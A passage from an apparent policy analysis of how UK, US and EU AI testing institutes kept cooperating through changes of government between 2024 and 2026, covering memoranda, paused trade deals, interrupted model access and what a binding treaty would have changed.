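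Sending tests across a border may sometimes be easier than sending evidence. In April the Commission could have sent UK AISI a set of tasks based on software used in European hospitals, and the institute could have run them on Mythos and returned only the scores. The Commission would have had to reveal what it was worried about and trust the institute to run the tests properly. Anthropic would also have had to let the institute run tests for someone else, so this approach still depends on the developer's contract.

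## Have the agreements outlasted changes of policy?

Like a developer's contract, a change of government can stop two institutes from working together, because a new government can drop a non-binding agreement without breaking any law. Since April 2024 the UK has had three prime ministers from two parties, and the US has replaced a president who set up a safety institute with one who rejects global governance of AI. If MOUs collapse when governments change, the UK–US memorandum should have collapsed by now.

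Neither the UK nor the US government has announced an end to their memorandum, and the two institutes have kept working together. The EU–US dialogue began in the same month as the memorandum, and one meeting has been made public. The UK and the EU had no agreement on AI testing, but both took part in two joint exercises published in 2025. A dash in the table means that no public information is available.

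| Link | Year | Signed or announced | Kept operating | Published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK–US | 2024 | Memorandum (April) | Joint tests before release | Reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 |
| UK–US | 2025 | Technology Prosperity Deal (September), paused in December | Joint work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards | Short accounts by the institutes and companies |
| UK–US | 2026 | Defence AI partnership (September) | Testing agreements between Microsoft and both institutes; British access interrupted, then restored | Joint paper on test logs, by July |
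| EU–US | 2024 | Commitment to a dialogue (April) | One meeting (July) | Summary of the meeting |
| EU–US | 2025 | — | Contact through the International Network | — |
| EU–US | 2026 | — | Contact through the Network | Network guidance only |
| UK–EU | 2024 | — | Contact through the Network | — |
| UK–EU | 2025 | — | Joint tests through the Network | Exercises on languages and agents |
| UK–EU | 2026 | Plan for a digital partnership (November) | Contact through the Network | Network guidance only |

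### The UK–US link under new governments

The first change came in the UK, where a Conservative government signed the memorandum and Labour took office three months later. That November the two institutes published their first joint report, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was the US institute's first evaluation of any kind, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The UK institute had already worked with Anthropic before the release of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the US institute had a practical reason to learn from it.

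Donald Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI the same day. In February, the UK and the US declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which the EU and about 60 countries supported. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government objected to the declaration's text. But the declaration was not about testing models, and British and European testers had just worked together on the language exercise that the Network presented in Paris that month.

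The UK renamed its institute days after the summit, and the US renamed its own in June. Both governments now put national security first, which made it easier for the institutes to agree on what to test. The AI Office covers a wider range of risks, so the new mandates probably moved the UK and US institutes closer to each other and further from the EU. CAISI's task of opposing foreign regulation widened the gap with the EU.

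UK policy changed less than the AI Security Institute's new name suggests. In February 2026 the institute announced grants for 60 research projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from a fund that had grown to £27 million.

The two institutes kept working together after the change of president and under their new names, but the public sees less of the results. In September 2025 OpenAI described how they had jointly attacked its safeguards against biological misuse and tested its products for security flaws. NIST reported that CAISI's research with UK AISI had led Anthropic and OpenAI to make "concrete security improvements". All of these organisations had an interest in making the work look useful, and they published less that outsiders could check than the institutes had in 2024, when their reports gave scores for each model. The institutes don't appear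 to have published a joint report of that kind since December 2024.

### The Technology Prosperity Deal

The two governments signed a second, broader memorandum at Chequers on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The full text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, sets out plans to advance the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The institutes were to work towards best practices in measurement and standards, improve understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff.

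The clause on staff exchanges is firmer than in 2024, when the institutes intended only to explore them, but the new text includes no commitment to a joint test. A week after the signing, NIST described the institutes' continuing work in almost the same words, but left out the staff exchanges.

This memorandum has review and exit terms, which the published summary of the 2024 one lacks. The governments planned to set up a ministerial working group within six months and to assess progress every year. Either could leave by written notice, which would take effect after 180 days if they couldn't agree on a date. But the memorandum becomes operative only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade deal, the Economic Prosperity Deal. The six-month and yearly deadlines run from when the memorandum becomes operative, so they may never have started.

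The US acted on that link with trade within three months. In December, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the UK had to make "substantial progress" in trade talks before work on the deal could resume, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025) attributed the pause to American concerns about British digital regulation and food standards. Neither account mentions a dispute over AI testing. The US stopped implementing the deal without leaving it, so the exit clause had no effect.

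Work restarted cautiously in February 2026, beginning with nuclear energy, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, relaying the same Financial Times report, added that the parts on AI and quantum computing were not moving forward. In late October, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) still called the revival partial. The two sides still disagreed over online safety rules and the UK's 2% tax on large digital companies' revenues, and the US was threatening 100% tariffs on countries that introduced such taxes.

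The pause doesn't seem to have stopped the institutes' work. In May 2026, with the AI part of the deal apparently still stalled, Microsoft announced agreements with both institutes on the same day (*Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*). The 2024 memorandum may have helped, because the Chequers text leaves existing agreements untouched. Keeping technical cooperation in its own document, separate from tariffs and food standards, probably made it more durable.

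### Access lost and regained

The most serious failure came in September 2026, when the UK-US memorandum did not prevent the White House from asking developers to hold new models back from UK AISI. In 2024, the institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* had described the memorandum as an agreement to "share model access". The official summary doesn't mention sharing access, so the institute may have been describing what it hoped for.

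British officials don't seem to have relied on it in public. In the letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Henry de Zoete, one of UK AISI's directors, referred to "long-standing arrangements" with developers. A government spokesperson mentioned working closely with the US. When the White House dropped the request in October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited a recent meeting between King Charles, ministers and technology executives, according to NDTV Profit. Asked whether the new understanding would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

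American policy was shifting more generally. According to The Straits Times, Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. Access might therefore have returned without British lobbying, and perhaps without the memorandum.

It had not lapsed again by the following month. On 1 December UK AISI published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI said the institute had examined a version that predated the model's November release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The institute had spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts.

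Other UK–US cooperation grew during the dispute over access. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reported on 23 September that the two defence ministries were setting up a partnership on AI and autonomous systems. The White House wanted American agencies to see the models first, but it evidently had no general objection to working with the British.

### The EU–US dialogue after 2024

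The Trade and Technology Council has not met since April 2024, when it announced the dialogue between the AI Office and the US institute. The two bodies met for the dialogue in Washington that July, but there is no public record of a second meeting. The AI Office and CAISI have stayed in contact through the International Network. Staff may also talk privately, but the two have not published any joint work outside the network.

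The change of president is only part of the explanation. The Atlantic Council notes that the US coordinated little with Europe on AI and national security even under Joe Biden, whose limits on chip exports treated some EU countries less favourably than others. The July 2024 meeting covered watermarking and weather models, so it gave the two bodies no shared work that staff would have missed when it stopped. By contrast, UK AISI and the US institute had already begun testing models together.

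The AI Office now has another source of information. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 for details of recent safety incidents, including their number and where they had affected the EU. Once the Office can get answers directly from American developers, it has less need to ask CAISI, which then has less control over what the EU learns.

### Britain's turn towards "middle powers"

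In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said the UK would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. She said this should not be seen as weakening the UK's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the US, Reuters reported. Agreements with Australia and Germany soon followed.

*UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (Martuscelli, 2026) reports that in June the business secretary, Peter Kyle, proposed a technology partnership with the EU similar to the one with the US. The US had paused its deal with the UK six months earlier. The EU's leaders agreed to a digital partnership in November, though on much vaguer terms.

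The policy and the effort to reassure the US both survived Andy Burnham's arrival as prime minister. Days before he took office, British diplomats told Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). Later events give Kendall's claim some support. The White House restricted British access in September, reportedly for American security reasons, before the UK had signed with Norway or announced its partnership with the EU. UK AISI then tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, in the same autumn that the UK was negotiating with the EU.

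The UK's agreement with Canada is better evidence of durability than its agreement with the US. Rishi Sunak's and Justin Trudeau's governments made the first UK–Canada agreement in 2024, and both men had left office by the time the two countries renewed it in October 2026. In the renewal, the Cabinet Office described the two national institutes as recommitting to cooperation. Neither country had to defend a law or a treaty to renew the agreement. But the two governments also agreed about most of the subject, so this was an easier test than the UK–US agreement faced.

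The newest agreement is the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, signed on 12 November. In it, ministers committed to explore sharing best practices on security, testing and evaluation, but the statement expressly creates no legal rights or obligations. Norway could be a useful partner on standards because, unlike Britain's, its national standards body can vote on standards the Commission has requested.

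These agreements could bring a common standard closer or lead to incompatible tests. If all ten members of the International Network made separate agreements with one another, there would be 45 agreements, and each pair could choose a different way of testing. If the UK instead made one with each of the other nine members and offered the same methods every time, its partners would be using compatible tests before any standards body had voted. The UK also coordinates the Network, so it could propose the same methods there.

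The published texts don't yet commit it to doing so. In the latest agreement, with Norway, ministers named no test and aimed only for "more complementary and interoperable" governance. The agreements also give partners different access to sensitive information. Canada can receive sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels, while Norway and the EU cannot, so partners with that access might develop methods that the others can't fully check. A short technical annex, identical in every agreement, would reduce that risk.

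Another drawback of relying on one hub is that several partners lose out when UK AISI loses access to models. They want to learn from the institute because it tests the most advanced models early. Burnham also wants to go beyond bilateral deals and have leaders ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

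### Would the cooperation have happened anyway?

UK AISI and CAISI may have kept working together simply because their staff and the developers found it useful. CAISI is small, and UK AISI has more testers. Developers also have an interest in working with both institutes. OpenAI wrote that frontier AI development must happen in close collaboration with allied governments, and Microsoft chose to sign with both institutes at the same time. If this explanation is right, the institutes would have worked together even without the memorandum.

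The UK–EU link supports this view, because British and European testers worked together for two years with no bilateral memorandum. They still had some form of agreement, since both belonged to the Network, which grew out of a non-binding statement that governments signed in Seoul in May 2024. The EU–US link also supports this view, because the two bodies had a written commitment but little joint work followed.

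There is at least one sign that the UK–US memorandum mattered. When Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it wrote that UK AISI had tested the model and shared the results with the US institute as part of a memorandum of understanding. Lawyers and cautious officials often want a written agreement before they send a company's results abroad, but Anthropic's consent may have been enough without one.

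Better evidence would come from a case in which only the agreement ended. If a memorandum expired while both institutes kept their staff, budgets and access to models, and they then stopped exchanging results, the memorandum must have helped sustain the exchange. If they continued, the memorandum was probably unnecessary. The pause in the Technology Prosperity Deal comes close to this, but the 2024 memorandum was still in place. In September 2026 the reverse happened, and access to models stopped while the memorandum remained. That shows the memorandum could not guarantee access, but not whether it helped the institutes share methods.

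Auditors or a parliamentary committee could answer much of the question from the institutes' own records. They could check how often the institutes exchanged test results before and after each political change, and whether officials cited the memorandum when they did. They could also check whether developers' contracts name the memorandum as a condition for sharing. If exchanges fell after particular people left, personal trust probably mattered more than either document.

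### What a binding agreement would have changed

A binding agreement would have helped in some of these episodes, but less than one might expect. Supporters of treaties would still say the episodes show how little an MOU protects.

| Episode | Probable effect of a binding agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Change of US president, January 2025 | The US would have had to give notice before leaving, but could still have cut its institute's staff |
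| Refusal to sign the Paris declaration, February 2025 | None, since the declaration was a separate text |
| New mandates, 2025 | Both institutes might have had to keep testing for an agreed list of risks, including any they no longer thought important |
| Pause of the Technology Prosperity Deal, December 2025 | A pause could have been a breach, unless the treaty was also conditional on trade |
| Export order (June) and request to withhold models (September), 2026 | The US might have owed the UK notice and reasons, but a security exception would probably have allowed both |
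| No further published EU–US meetings after July 2024 | The two bodies would have had to meet, though not to do anything useful |

Governments usually insist on a national security exception in agreements about sensitive technology, and it would apply just when British testers most needed access. American presidents have also left treaties without asking the Senate. In 2020 Trump gave six months' notice and withdrew the US from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over members' territory. Six months is a long time in frontier AI, and the same notice period could have let UK AISI finish testing several models.

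A duty to give notice would have been the most useful part of a treaty in 2026. If the White House had told the British government ten days before asking developers to withhold their models, the two governments could have agreed that American agencies would test first and British ones soon after. They could also put a promise to give notice in an MOU, which the White House might be more willing to accept, although the promise would be easier to break than a treaty duty.

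The Centre for European Reform (2026) warned that EU governments could hesitate to improve Britain's terms if they expect Reform UK to win power within a few years and drop the deal. That worry applies most to binding trade agreements, which take years to negotiate and are hard to undo. The EU would lose little if a later British government dropped an arrangement between UK AISI and the AI Office on how to run tests.
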